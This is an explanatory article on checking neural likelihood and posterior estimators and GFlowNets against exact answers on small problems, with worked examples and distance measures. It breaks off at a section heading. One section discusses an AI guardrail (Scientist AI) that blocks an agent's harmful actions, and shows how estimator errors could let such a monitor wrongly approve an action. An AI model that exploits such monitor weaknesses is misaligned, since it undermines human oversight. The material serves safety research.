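# Checking neural likelihood and posterior estimators against exact computation on small problems

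## What the networks estimate and why they are checked on small problems

A neural likelihood estimator is a neural network that approximates how probable some data would be if a given theory were true. A neural posterior estimator approximates how probable the theory is, given the data. Scientists in fields such as particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience train these networks because exact calculation would take too long. On a small enough problem, exact calculation is still possible, so a researcher can compare the network's answer with the correct one. This comparison is also useful in AI safety, where some researchers propose using a network to evaluate theories about the world.

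### A worked example

Someone sees wet grass in the morning and wonders whether it rained in the night. Her *prior*, the probability she would have given rain before looking, is 0.25. A sprinkler on a timer also runs one night in five, whatever the weather, and she does not know whether it ran. The table lists every combination, with invented numbers.

| Rain | Sprinkler | Probability of the combination | Probability of wet grass in that case | Product |
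|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| yes | no | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| no | yes | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| no | no | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The *likelihood* of a theory is the probability it gives to the observed data. If it rained, the sprinkler could have been on or off, so the likelihood of "it rained" is a sum over both possibilities: 0.2 × 1.00 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.92. For "it did not rain", the same sum gives 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20. A likelihood with the unobserved part summed out is called a *marginal likelihood*.

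Prior times likelihood gives each theory a weight, 0.25 × 0.92 = 0.23 for rain and 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15 for no rain. The weights add up to 0.38, which is the *normalising constant*, written Z. Dividing by it gives the *posterior*, about 0.61 for rain and 0.39 for no rain. In symbols,

p(theory | data) = p(theory) × p(data | theory) / Z.

Statisticians often call Z the marginal likelihood of the whole model, because the sum now runs over the rain as well. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) uses the term this way.

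The lawn example needed four rows, and adding a leaking hose next door as another unknown would make it eight. With n unobserved yes-or-no facts, the likelihood of a single theory is a sum of 2ⁿ terms. That is 1,024 terms for ten facts, about a billion for thirty, and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. A machine adding a billion terms a second would need some 40 trillion years to finish the last sum. Some problems have a structure that allows a shortcut, but many do not. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with wet grass. The probability of wet grass given rain is easy to state, but finding the probability of rain given wet grass requires considering every other kind of weather and every circumstance that nobody mentioned. Computing Z requires a second sum, over all the theories. If the theories are graphs or sentences,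 their number also grows very rapidly with their length.

### Three kinds of network

Many scientific models are easy to run, but their likelihoods are hard to evaluate. Papamakarios, Sterratt and Murray (2019), in *Sequential Neural Likelihood*, describe a simulator as a program that takes parameters, calls a random number generator and outputs data. Each run draws a sample from the likelihood but does not compute its value. According to *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026), the usual obstacles are unobserved variables inside the program and the amount of computation needed to evaluate the likelihood.

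*Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a thrown ball. The parameter is the angle of the throw, the data are the measured distance, and a tailwind of unknown strength corresponds to the sprinkler. One could integrate over the wind by hand here, but real simulators may have thousands of such variables.

**Neural likelihood estimation** trains a network q that takes an angle θ as input and outputs a probability density over distances x. The researchers draw many angles, simulate a distance for each, and adjust the network to maximise the sum of log q(x | θ) over the simulated pairs. Papamakarios and colleagues show that, with many simulations, this objective equals a constant minus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true likelihood and q. The divergence measures mismatch and is zero only when two distributions coincide, so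 the best possible network matches the true likelihood wherever the training angles fall. With a limited number of simulations, the network is most accurate where those angles are dense. Papamakarios and colleagues therefore simulate in rounds, each time drawing parameters from the current estimate of the posterior.

The network estimates only the likelihood. To get a posterior, the researcher multiplies by the prior and runs a sampler, usually Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits parameter values in proportion to their posterior probability. Deistler and colleagues show a case in which the network has converged well but a badly tuned chain still returns the wrong posterior, so a poor final answer does not by itself show that the network is at fault.

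**Neural posterior estimation** uses the same simulated pairs in reverse, training a network to take a distance and output a distribution over angles by minimising the average of −log q(θ | x). Deistler and colleagues train such a network on 1,000 simulated throws, then obtain posteriors for 13, 15 and 16 metres with one pass each. At 13 metres the posterior has two peaks, because a low throw and a high throw can both land there but a middling one cannot. A network that can only output a single bell curve would have to spread it over the middling angles. Practitioners therefore favour normalising flows, which are networks that turn a simple distribution into a complicated one through a series of invertible steps.

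A posterior network needs no sampler, but it learns the posterior under the prior that produced its training pairs. A likelihood network can be used with a new prior without retraining. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes the choice as one between fast answers that are sensitive to a mismatched prior and more robust answers that require sampling every time.

**GFlowNets** (generative flow networks) build discrete objects such as graphs, strings or sets step by step. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) defines them by their target. Training pushes the network towards producing each object with probability proportional to a given weight, called the reward. If the reward is prior times likelihood, the network learns to sample from the posterior.

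The lawn example is small enough to do this by hand. Each object is an explanation of the wet grass, built from nothing by adding "rain", adding "sprinkler" or stopping. The rewards are in the last column of the table. If 0.38 units of water enter at the start, 0.03 stop at once, 0.205 flow to "rain" and 0.145 flow to "sprinkler". At "rain", 0.18 stop and 0.025 go on to "both". At "sprinkler", 0.12 stop and 0.025 go on to "both". The amount that stops at each explanation equals its reward, and the inflow at the start is Z. The network is trained to find the proportions in which the water divides.

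One way to train it is trajectory balance, due to Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*. The network learns an estimate of Z, forward probabilities for building and backward probabilities for taking apart. Along every route, correct values satisfy

Z × (product of forward probabilities) = reward × (product of backward probabilities),

and the loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. On the route through "rain" to "both", the left side is 0.38 × 0.539 × 0.122 and the right side is 0.05 × 0.5, both 0.025. Whitammer and colleagues prove that any network which minimises this loss globally samples exactly from the target distribution.

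Two features of GFlowNets affect how to check them. Since "both" can arise in two orders, its total probability is a sum over routes, and *GFlowNet-EM for learning compositional latent variable models* (2023) points out that this sum can be intractable. The training signal is also weaker in one respect. Simulated pairs are samples from the right distribution, whereas a GFlowNet receives only the rewards of the objects it visits during training, so it can miss a whole family of good explanations. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues compare the task to finding all the world's mountains with little more than an altimeter, and they accept that only visiting every spot would guarantee success.

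### Amortisation and its errors

A conventional method such as MCMC starts afresh with every new data set. An *amortised estimator* is a network trained once, with considerable computation, and then used on each new data set with almost none. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues give the example of NASA's Orbiting Carbon Observatory-2 satellite, which takes about a million measurements of light spectra a day, each of which needs its own posterior. Posterior estimation is fully amortised because one forward pass gives the posterior for a new observation, as *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) notes. Likelihood estimation amortises only the likelihood, so the sampling must still be done each time. A GFlowNet is amortised across data sets when the data are part of its input.

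This speed comes with an error that Zammit-Mangion and colleagues call the amortisation gap, which arises when training is incomplete, the network is too inflexible, or both. Training minimises an average over simulated problems, so an imperfect network can have a low average error and still be badly wrong on a problem that rarely came up. Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, add that accuracy degrades when the process behind the data differs from the one used in training. Deistler and colleagues warn that the network may then return a spurious posterior instead of a very wide one, so the output may not look doubtful. This could happen if a gust carried the ball further than any simulated throw.

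The training loss also does not show how accurate the network is. In likelihood and posterior estimation, the loss includes an unknown constant due to randomness that no network could remove, so the same loss could mean a small or large mismatch between the estimated and exact distributions. A GFlowNet's loss would be zero on every route if the network were exactly right, but researchers measure it only on the routes they sample, and in practice it does not reach zero.

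This is why the networks are checked on small problems. An *instance* is one particular inference problem, with its model, data and question. It is *tractable* if someone can compute its exact answer with the resources at hand. That answer, computed without any network, is the *exact reference*. In the lawn example the reference is 0.61, so a network that returns 0.50 is wrong by 0.11, whatever its loss curve looks like.

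### Why the check matters for Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025 as a safer alternative to AI agents. It would explain and predict without having goals of its own. One intended use is as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

The 2025 design has a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, a neural network that answers questions. An answer is an average of the theories' predictions, each weighted by the theory's posterior probability. A theory's prior probability falls exponentially with its length in bits. If each extra bit halves the prior, a theory ten bits longer than another must make the data 1,024 times more probable to have the same posterior probability.

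A theory refers to only some aspects of the world, and the data record only some, so computing the likelihood of the data under a theory requires a sum over everything else. That sum cannot be computed at scale. Bengio and colleagues say that the inference machine may estimate the likelihood instead, in which case the network that uses the theories' weights would also help to set them.

They expect a network with limited compute to be biased against theories that make inference computationally demanding. Such theories tend to be detailed and concentrate their probability on a few configurations of the data. The network will have difficulty finding those configurations, so it will underestimate the likelihood and therefore the theory's posterior. They treat this as a natural preference for theories one can actually use. Quantum physics covers large molecules in principle, but nobody can predict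 much about them directly from its equations, and chemistry is useful because it takes less computation to apply. This defence is reasonable as long as the two theories agree on the question at hand. If they disagree and the more demanding theory is right, the system will have rejected the correct theory because it was hard to compute.

Suppose two theories should have equal weight. The probability that an action causes harm is 20 per cent under the first theory and 0.1 per cent under the second, so the correct average is about 10 per cent. If the network underestimates the first theory's likelihood by a factor of 100, the average drops to about 0.3 per cent, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1 per cent allows the action. Small errors can produce a factor of 100 because the likelihoods of independent observations multiply. An underestimate of 1 per cent on each of about 460 observations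 is enough.

Bengio and colleagues stress that the global optimum of the training objective gives exactly the right probabilities and that more compute brings the network closer to them. But any actual network has had finite compute, and they acknowledge that researchers have so far tried these methods only on theories short enough for a fairly small network to generate.

The newer version of the design depends on the estimator just as much. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a Predictor takes a statement and a context and returns an approximate posterior probability that the statement is true. It can answer directly or average over intermediate statements, which a second component, the Explainer, proposes and the Predictor also evaluates. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues), an overview from LawZero,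 the organisation building the system, describes a generator that is allowed to produce misleading arguments because a neutral estimator checks them. The accuracy of the estimator's own probabilities is a separate question, and the formal safety argument in the 2026 paper does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or compute.

Does such a network match the exact answer where one is available? Does the match extend to larger instances, where nobody can compute the answer? Could the network be accurate only where someone can check it?

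## How exact answers are computed, and up to what size

### Listing every possibility

The table for the wet lawn is an example of *enumeration*, which means listing every combination, computing its weight and adding up the weights. This works for any finite problem where you can compute each weight. The computing time is the number of combinations times the time needed for one weight, and the number of combinations usually grows fast as the problem gets larger.

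The number of possible *Bayesian networks* grows quickly with the number of variables. A Bayesian network uses arrows from "parents" to "children" to describe how variables depend on one another. Following the arrows can never lead back to the starting variable, so the network is a *directed acyclic graph*, or DAG. For a researcher who wants to learn the arrows from data, every possible DAG is a hypothesis. With three variables, each of the three pairs can have no arrow or an arrow in either direction, which makes 27 graphs. Two of these contain a cycle, leaving 25 DAGs. Four variables allow 543. The larger counts below come from *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Sharma and Lahlou, 2025), and the times assume a program that scores a million graphs a second.

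| Nodes | Number of DAGs | Time to score them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29,281 | 0.03 seconds |
| 6 | about 3.8 million | 4 seconds |
| 7 | about 1.1 billion | 19 minutes |
| 8 | about 780 billion | 9 days |
| 10 | about 4 × 10¹⁸ | 130,000 years |
| 13 | about 2 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10¹⁷ years |

*Generalizing Metropolis-Hastings for DAG Sampling* (Nikzad and Koivisto, 2026) puts the limit for computing the full posterior at five nodes. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) enumerated every graph of that size to check a GFlowNet. Judging by the table, a fast program could probably handle six or seven nodes. Under the usual priors, a graph's weight is a product of one *local score* per node, which depends only on that node's parents. Seven nodes have 448 possible local scores in total, so a program can compute these once and then score each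 graph with seven lookups. Eight nodes would be difficult, and nine would take decades.

### Reusing partial sums

*Dynamic programming* computes the same sum without listing every term. It stores partial sums that many terms have in common.

Suppose the woman with the lawn checks it every morning, and the weather has some persistence. Rain follows a rainy night with probability 0.6 and a dry night with probability 0.2. This is a *hidden Markov model*, a chain of unobserved states in which each state depends only on the one before and produces one observation. The *forward algorithm* keeps two numbers: the probability of everything observed so far together with rain last night, and the same with no rain last night. After one wet morning these are 0.23 and 0.15, as in the original example. After a second wet morning they become

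rain: (0.23 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.2) × 0.92 = 0.155

no rain: (0.23 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.8) × 0.20 = 0.042.

Their sum, 0.197, is the likelihood of two wet mornings, and the posterior probability that it rained last night is 0.155 / 0.197, or about 0.78. Summing over all four weather sequences gives the same result. Each extra night doubles the number of sequences, but the forward algorithm only repeats the two lines above. For a hundred nights, it takes several hundred multiplications instead of a sum over about 10³⁰ sequences. With K possible states, the number of operations grows in proportion to K² times the length of the chain.

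DAGs are not chains, but they also allow partial sums. Every DAG has at least one node without children, and removing that node leaves a smaller DAG. A program can therefore work upwards through sets of nodes, storing for each set the total weight of all DAGs on it. The complication is that a DAG with two childless nodes turns up twice, so the program has to subtract the repeats. If every local score is 1, the total weight is simply the number of graphs, and for three nodes the calculation is

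3 × 4 × 3 − 3 × 4 × 1 + 1 = 25.

The first term counts the ways to pick one childless node (3), give it any parents from the other two (4) and put any DAG on those two (3). The second term subtracts the cases with two chosen childless nodes, and the last adds back the graph in which all three are childless. When the local scores are real values instead of all ones, the same recursion gives the normalising constant Z.

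The running time depends on the number of subsets of variables, which grows much more slowly than the number of graphs. According to *Computing Posterior Probabilities of Structural Features in Bayesian Networks* (2012), computing the exact posterior probabilities of all possible arrows among n variables takes time proportional to n3ⁿ if the number of parents per node has a fixed limit. *Advances in exact Bayesian structure discovery in Bayesian networks* (2012) describes a faster algorithm that computes the probability of one arrow in time proportional to n2ⁿ. For 25 nodes, n3ⁿ is about 21 trillion and n2ⁿ is about 840 million.

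The faster algorithm sums over the orders in which the nodes can be arranged, so it counts a graph once for every order that fits its arrows. The empty graph on three nodes fits six orders, while a chain of two arrows fits only one. This effectively shifts the prior toward graphs that fit many orders. If a network has correctly learned the posterior under a uniform prior over graphs, its output will therefore differ from this reference.

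Memory is also a limit. *A Parallel Algorithm for Exact Bayesian Structure Discovery in Bayesian Networks* (2014) reports that storage and time both grow as n2ⁿ for n nodes. At eight bytes each, storing n2ⁿ numbers takes roughly 7 gigabytes for 25 nodes and 260 gigabytes for 30.

Nikzad and Koivisto say that exact algorithms of this family are practical up to around 25 nodes, while *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling* (Nikzad, Zhilkin and colleagues, 2025) gives a limit of about 20. At these sizes, the algorithms can compute the exact probability that an arrow runs from one variable to another, or that one variable is an ancestor of another through a chain of arrows. Some also draw independent graphs from the exact posterior. Finding only the most probable graph is feasible up to about 30 nodes, and up to around 100 in favourable cases.

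When there are too many graphs to enumerate, it is no longer possible to list all their probabilities, since no computer could store an entry for each graph on 25 nodes. A researcher who has Z can still find the exact posterior probability of any particular graph by dividing its weight by Z.

### Eliminating one variable at a time

*Variable elimination* extends the forward algorithm to other patterns of dependence. To eliminate a variable, the program multiplies all the factors that contain it and sums the product over the variable's possible values. This leaves a new factor over the variable's neighbours, which become neighbours of one another. If each variable has two possible values, eliminating a variable with k neighbours at that point requires a table of 2ᵏ⁺¹ entries.

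Eliminating variables in a bad order creates large tables. The *treewidth* of a problem is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has when it is eliminated, under the best possible order. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the treewidth but, for a fixed treewidth, only in proportion to the number of variables. Finding the best order is a hard problem, so programs generally use rules of thumb.

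A ring is a good place to see this, because it is small enough to solve in several ways. Take n variables in a circle, each equal to +1 or −1, and give each configuration the weight

exp(J × the sum of the products of neighbours).

A positive J favours configurations in which neighbours agree. Physicists use this as a simple model of a magnet.

With n = 4 and J = 1 there are 16 configurations. In two of them all four variables agree, so the four products add up to 4 and the weight is e⁴, or 54.598. In another two the signs alternate, so the sum is −4 and the weight is e⁻⁴, or 0.018. In the remaining 12, two neighbouring pairs agree and two disagree, which gives a sum of 0 and a weight of 1. Therefore

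Z = 2 × 54.598 + 12 × 1 + 2 × 0.018 = 121.23.

Each of the two configurations in which everything agrees has probability 54.598 / 121.23, or about 0.45.

The second way is to travel round the ring. Each step multiplies the weight by e^J if the next variable agrees with the current one and by e^−J if it does not. These factors fit into a 2 × 2 matrix, with e^J on the diagonal and e^−J elsewhere. Multiplying the matrix by itself n times adds up the weights of all routes with n steps. A ring has to end at the value where it began, so Z is the sum of the diagonal entries of the result. That sum equals the sum of the nth powers of the matrix's two eigenvalues, e^J + e^−J and e^J − e^−J, which gives

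Z = (2 cosh J)ⁿ + (2 sinh J)ⁿ.

For n = 4 and J = 1 this is 3.0862⁴ + 2.3504⁴ = 90.71 + 30.52 = 121.23, the same as before. For n = 100 the formula takes no longer to evaluate, and the sum over 10³⁰ configurations comes to about 9 × 10⁴⁸.

So a very large problem can still be tractable. The next table compares some arrangements of two-valued variables. Its last column gives the approximate number of table entries that elimination needs.

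| Arrangement | Variables | Treewidth | Configurations | Entries for elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1,000 | 1 | 10³⁰¹ | 4,000 |
| Ring | 1,000 | 2 | 10³⁰¹ | 8,000 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 100 | 10 | 10³⁰ | 200,000 |
| Every pair interacts | 40 | 39 | 10¹² | 10¹² |

The chain of a thousand variables is trivial, while forty variables that all interact would strain an ordinary computer. Two problems with the same pattern of connections, and therefore the same treewidth, can still differ enormously in difficulty, depending on their interaction strengths. If all pairs among the forty variables interact with the same strength, the weight depends only on how many variables equal +1. There are 41 possible counts, so the sum has 41 terms, each multiplied by the number of ways to get that count. This shortcut disappears when each pair has its own strength.

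### Closed forms

Enumeration does not work for a quantity that can take any value in a range, because there are infinitely many values to list. For some models, though, the integral over those values has an exact formula.

Suppose it rained on seven of ten nights, the nights were independent, and each had the same chance of rain p. Suppose also that every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally plausible before we saw the record. The marginal likelihood of this particular sequence of nights is the integral of p⁷(1 − p)³ from 0 to 1, which equals 7! × 3! / 11!, or 1/1320. The posterior for p is a beta distribution with mean 8/12. The uniform prior is also a beta distribution, and statisticians call a prior *conjugate* when the posterior stays in the same family. More data adds hardly any computation, because only the counts of rainy and dry nights matter.

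The local scores for DAGs come from the same kind of calculation. The arrows in a Bayesian network have unknown strengths, and the researcher has to integrate over them before comparing graphs. Nikzad and Koivisto name two standard closed forms for this integral, the BDeu score for discrete data and the BGe score for continuous data. Once the strengths are integrated out, enumeration or dynamic programming is used to sum over the graphs.

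*Gaussian processes* give a closed form for unknown functions. A Gaussian process is a prior under which the function's values at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. If the measurements y have Gaussian noise, their log marginal likelihood is

−½ yᵀC⁻¹y − ½ log det C − (n/2) log 2π,

where C is the n × n matrix of covariances between measurements, including the noise. The standard method of computing this takes about n³/3 arithmetic operations. A thousand measurements need some 300 million, which is quick, but a hundred thousand need 300 trillion and 80 gigabytes just to store C. The formula also assumes that the researcher has fixed the settings of C, such as how smooth the function is. If these are unknown as well, she has to integrate over them numerically, and the result is only as exact as that integration.

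### Checking the reference

A program that computes an exact answer can contain mistakes. If a network's output differs from the program's wrong answer, a researcher may spend weeks trying to fix the network.

*An Exact Marginal Likelihood for Inference under Careless Responding* (Kim, 2026) shows how to test such a program. It concerns surveys in which an unknown share of people answer without reading the questions. Kim treats each score as coming either from a model of attentive respondents or from an unknown distribution of careless ones. With conjugate priors, Kim integrates out both the share of careless answers and their distribution, which leaves a sum over how many of the answers at each score were attentive. For 500 people spread evenly over 41 possible scores, the sum has more than 10⁴⁵ terms. Kim's dynamic program computes it in a number of operations proportional to n(n + m) for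 n people and m scores. Here n(n + m) is about 270,000, and computing the sum and its gradient takes around 5 milliseconds on a laptop.

To check the programme, Kim compared it with direct enumeration on 80 small configurations. These covered two models of attentive answering, four sets of counts and four choices of prior. Some of the counts were chosen to be difficult, with no answers at some scores or all of them bunched together. The largest difference in log-likelihood was 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵, about the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

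This is strong evidence that the programme adds up the terms correctly, but it does not test the formula for the terms, because the enumeration used the same one. An error in the integration over the careless distribution would have affected both calculations equally, and a separate numerical integration would be needed to catch it. The test cases also had only four possible scores and at most nine respondents, so no sum had more than 108 terms. The dynamic programme's recursion is provably correct at every size, which leaves only the code and the rounding in doubt, whereas a neural network that matches 80 small cases has no such proof for larger ones.

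Rounding can cause serious errors on larger problems. The likelihood of a thousand independent observations with probability 0.1 each is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which standard arithmetic rounds to zero. Programs avoid this by working with logarithms or, as Kim does, by rescaling after each step. Subtracting large numbers can also erase a small result. Standard arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so 10²⁰ + 1 − 10²⁰ comes out as 0. The recursion over sets of nodes subtracts large totals from one another, so it can make the same error. A researcher can also estimate an arrow's probability from graphs drawn from the exact posterior. This estimate has sampling noise but no systematic error. With 10,000 graphs, the estimate for an arrow with a true probability of 0.5 would typically be off by about 0.005.

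Some errors can be caught without comparing the results to a second program's. With every local score set to 1, the recursion for DAGs should return 25, 543 and 29,281, the numbers of DAGs on three, four and five variables. Under the BDeu and BGe scores, two graphs that imply the same conditional independences should get identical scores. For example, if A and B are the only variables, an arrow from A to B should score the same as an arrow from B to A. The probabilities of all possible data sets should add up to one. In the rain example, 120 different sequences have seven rainy nights out of ten, and each has probability 1/1320, so the probability of that count is 1/11. The other ten counts have the same probability, so the total is one.

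### Long simulations as a substitute

When a problem is too large for any of these methods, researchers often compare the network with a long MCMC run. Nikzad and Koivisto note that MCMC is guaranteed to be accurate if it runs long enough, but it is hard to know how long that is.

A simple Markov chain can give a wrong reference answer even on the ring of four. With J raised to 3, a configuration in which all the variables agree has weight e¹², or about 163,000. Suppose the chain starts from all +1 and proposes flipping one variable at a time. Any first flip leads to a configuration of weight 1, which the chain accepts with probability 1/163,000. After 10,000 proposals there is a 94 per cent chance that it has never moved. The estimated probability of the starting configuration would then be 1, when the exact answer is 0.50. Several chains started from the same place would probably give the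 same estimate. Judged against that estimate, a network that had correctly learned both configurations would seem to be wrong by 0.50.

Better samplers reduce this risk. For DAGs, Nikzad and colleagues ran 20 billion steps on each data set in their speed tests, compared with the few million they describe in published simulations. Nikzad and Koivisto later found that this improved sampler had still inherited restrictions on how it could move between graphs, and they designed new moves to loosen them. They still describe large, high-dimensional data sets as beyond current methods.

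Some approximations have a proven error bound. The sampler speeds up its sums by discarding parent sets with very low scores, and a theorem bounds how much this can change the posterior. A researcher can choose the bound in advance, for instance so that no event's probability changes by more than 0.01. The guarantee covers only the chain's target distribution, which the chain may still fail to explore.

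A long run is therefore a second estimate, and a researcher should report it as one. If it disagrees with the network, either could be wrong, and even if they agree, both may have missed the same group of graphs, particularly if the network trained on graphs found by similar small steps.

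## How a network's output is compared with the exact answer

### Finding the probability that the network assigns

A likelihood network directly outputs a density for any angle and distance it receives, as does a posterior network built as a normalising flow. With one or two unknown parameters, a researcher can evaluate the density on a fine grid and compare it with the exact values. For a likelihood network, she first multiplies the density by the prior at each grid point and divides by the sum of these products. This gives a posterior without MCMC, so sampling errors do not affect the comparison.

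A GFlowNet outputs only the probability of each building step. Suppose that a GFlowNet trained on the wet lawn stops at once with probability 0.08, adds "rain" first with probability 0.50 and adds "sprinkler" first with probability 0.42. After "rain" it adds "sprinkler" with probability 0.2, and after "sprinkler" it adds "rain" with probability 0.1. The probability of "both" is the sum over two routes, 0.50 × 0.2 + 0.42 × 0.1 = 0.142. The exact answer is 0.05 / 0.38, or 0.132. The network gives "rain" alone 0.400 instead of 0.474, and "sprinkler" alone 0.378 instead of 0.316.

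A graph with K arrows can be built by K! routes, because the arrows can be added in any order (Deleu, 2024, *Generative Flow Networks*). A five-node graph with all ten arrows therefore has 3.6 million routes. Dynamic programming avoids listing them. *GFlowNets and Variational Inference* (Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues, 2022) starts with the empty object, which is reached with probability 1, and works through the partly built objects in order. For each object, it multiplies the probability of reaching each object one step earlier by the probability of the step between them, then adds the results. This sum is the probability of reaching the object, and multiplying it by the object's stopping probability gives the probability that the network returns it.

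The work grows in proportion to the number of objects plus the number of steps between them. For graphs on three nodes, there are 25 objects and 48 ways to add an arrow. For five nodes, there are 29,281 objects and fewer than 300,000 ways, which a computer handles easily.

When there are too many objects for this, da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, estimate the sum from samples. They take a finished object apart at random, using the backward probabilities, and divide the forward probability of the resulting route by its backward probability. They average this ratio over many routes to estimate the object's probability. If the two ways of taking "both" apart are equally likely, the ratio is 0.100 / 0.5 = 0.200 for one and 0.042 / 0.5 = 0.084 for the other. Their average is again 0.142.

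The estimate is right on average, but it can be badly wrong in practice. If a network always adds the ten arrows of a graph in the same order, and the backward steps are uniformly random, only about one sampled route in 3.6 million will match that order. A thousand samples will almost certainly all give a ratio of zero, so the estimate will be zero even if the network produces this graph often.

A researcher could also count how often each object turns up, but this needs many more samples than there are objects. If all 29,281 graphs had equal probability, 10,000 draws from a perfect sampler would miss about 71 per cent of them. Sampling noise alone would then produce a total variation distance of about 0.71 between the observed frequencies and the exact posterior.

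### Measures of distance

Suppose, for example, that four objects have weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, which sum to 10, so the target probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The table compares three faulty samplers with this target. Here p is the exact distribution, q is the sampler's distribution, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and logarithms are natural.

| | Always the first | All equally often | Never the fourth |
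|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 each | 0.44, 0.33, 0.22, 0 |
| Total variation | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy of the best classifier | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| KL(p‖q) | infinite | 0.106 | infinite |
| KL(q‖p) | 0.916 | 0.122 | 0.105 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.274 | 0.028 | 0.036 |
| Largest log-ratio | infinite | 0.916 | infinite |
| Mean-reward accuracy | 100 | 83 | 100 |

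*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. For the first sampler that is (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.6. It is also the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. Here that event is "one of the last three objects", which has probability 0.6 under the target and 0 under the sampler. If a posterior over theories is off by 0.005 in total variation, any probability computed by averaging over the theories is off by at most 0.005. That error could still matter for a guardrail that blocks actions with more than a 1 per cent chance of harm.

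Total variation distance is insensitive to errors on rare objects. If a sampler never returns an object of probability 0.001, its total variation distance from the exact distribution may be only 0.001, even though its relative error on that object is 100%.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* has two directions. KL(p‖q) is the sum of p × log(p/q), where p is the exact distribution and q is the sampler's. It averages over the exact distribution, so it is large when the sampler gives far too little probability to objects that should appear, and infinite if it gives any of them zero probability. Most networks give every object at least a tiny probability, so in practice the result is large but finite. If a sampler gave the fourth object, whose exact probability is 0.1, a probability of 10⁻²⁰, that object alone would contribute 0.1 × log(0.1 / 10⁻²⁰), or about 4.4.

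KL(q‖p) averages over the sampler's own output, so it penalises objects that appear too often more than objects that are missing. If a sampler misses half the posterior mass but gets the other half in the right proportions, its KL(q‖p) is log 2, or 0.69. Whitammer and colleagues saw the difference between the two directions when they trained on each, using a grid with four separate peaks. Training on KL(p‖q) found all four peaks but modelled them imprecisely, while training on KL(q‖p) can reach a low loss without finding them all.

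KL(q‖p) has a practical advantage for GFlowNets, because one can bound it without summing over routes. Whitammer and colleagues note that a divergence between distributions over routes is at least as large as the divergence between the finished objects. Suppose an exact program has supplied Z. The researcher samples routes from the network and averages the logarithm of

Z × (forward probability) / (reward × backward probability).

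This estimates an upper bound on KL(q‖p). If the backward steps are uniform, the bound for the faulty lawn network is 0.024, while the true value is 0.012. Like the divergence, the bound can miss objects to which the network gives too little probability, because the network may never sample a route to them.

By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation is at most the square root of half the divergence, in either direction. This limit can also expose mistakes in published numbers. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) compares small transformers, the type of network used in language models, with exact posteriors. For hidden Markov models, it reports an average divergence of 0.00011 and an average total variation of 0.018, but that divergence implies an average total variation of at most 0.0074. Unless the two averages cover different predictions,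 at least one of them is wrong or uses another definition. Both figures are small, but the discrepancy is a reason to publish the probabilities along with the scores.

The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* is the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of p and q from their midpoint, (p + q)/2. Whitammer and colleagues chose it because swapping p and q doesn't change its value. It never exceeds log 2, but it is insensitive to missing rare objects. If the network gives zero probability to an object whose exact probability is 0.001, the divergence increases by only about 0.00035.

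The *largest log-ratio* is the largest value of |log(q/p)| over all objects. The sampler that returns all four objects equally often gives the fourth 2.5 times its proper probability, so its largest log-ratio is log 2.5, or 0.916. If this measure is small, every event, including rare ones, has nearly the right probability in relative terms. But the measure can be large because of an object too improbable to affect most questions. For example, a network that gives 10⁻¹⁵ to an object whose probability should be 10⁻¹² is off by a factor of 1,000. Computing the measure also requires q for every object, so samples alone are not enough.

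*Classifier two-sample accuracy* requires only samples. The researcher mixes equal numbers of exact and network samples and trains a classifier to tell them apart. An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than chance. For the sampler that always returns the first object, the best classifier labels the first object "network" and the rest "exact". It correctly labels every network sample and 60 per cent of the exact ones, so its accuracy is 0.8. In general, the best possible accuracy is (1 + total variation) / 2. A trained classifier may be much less accurate than this, so high accuracy on fresh samples shows that the distributions differ, but 0.5 may only mean that the classifier is weak. The test suits problems of intermediate size, such as graphs on 20 nodes, where exact samples are available but a full list of probabilities is not.

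### Comparing summaries

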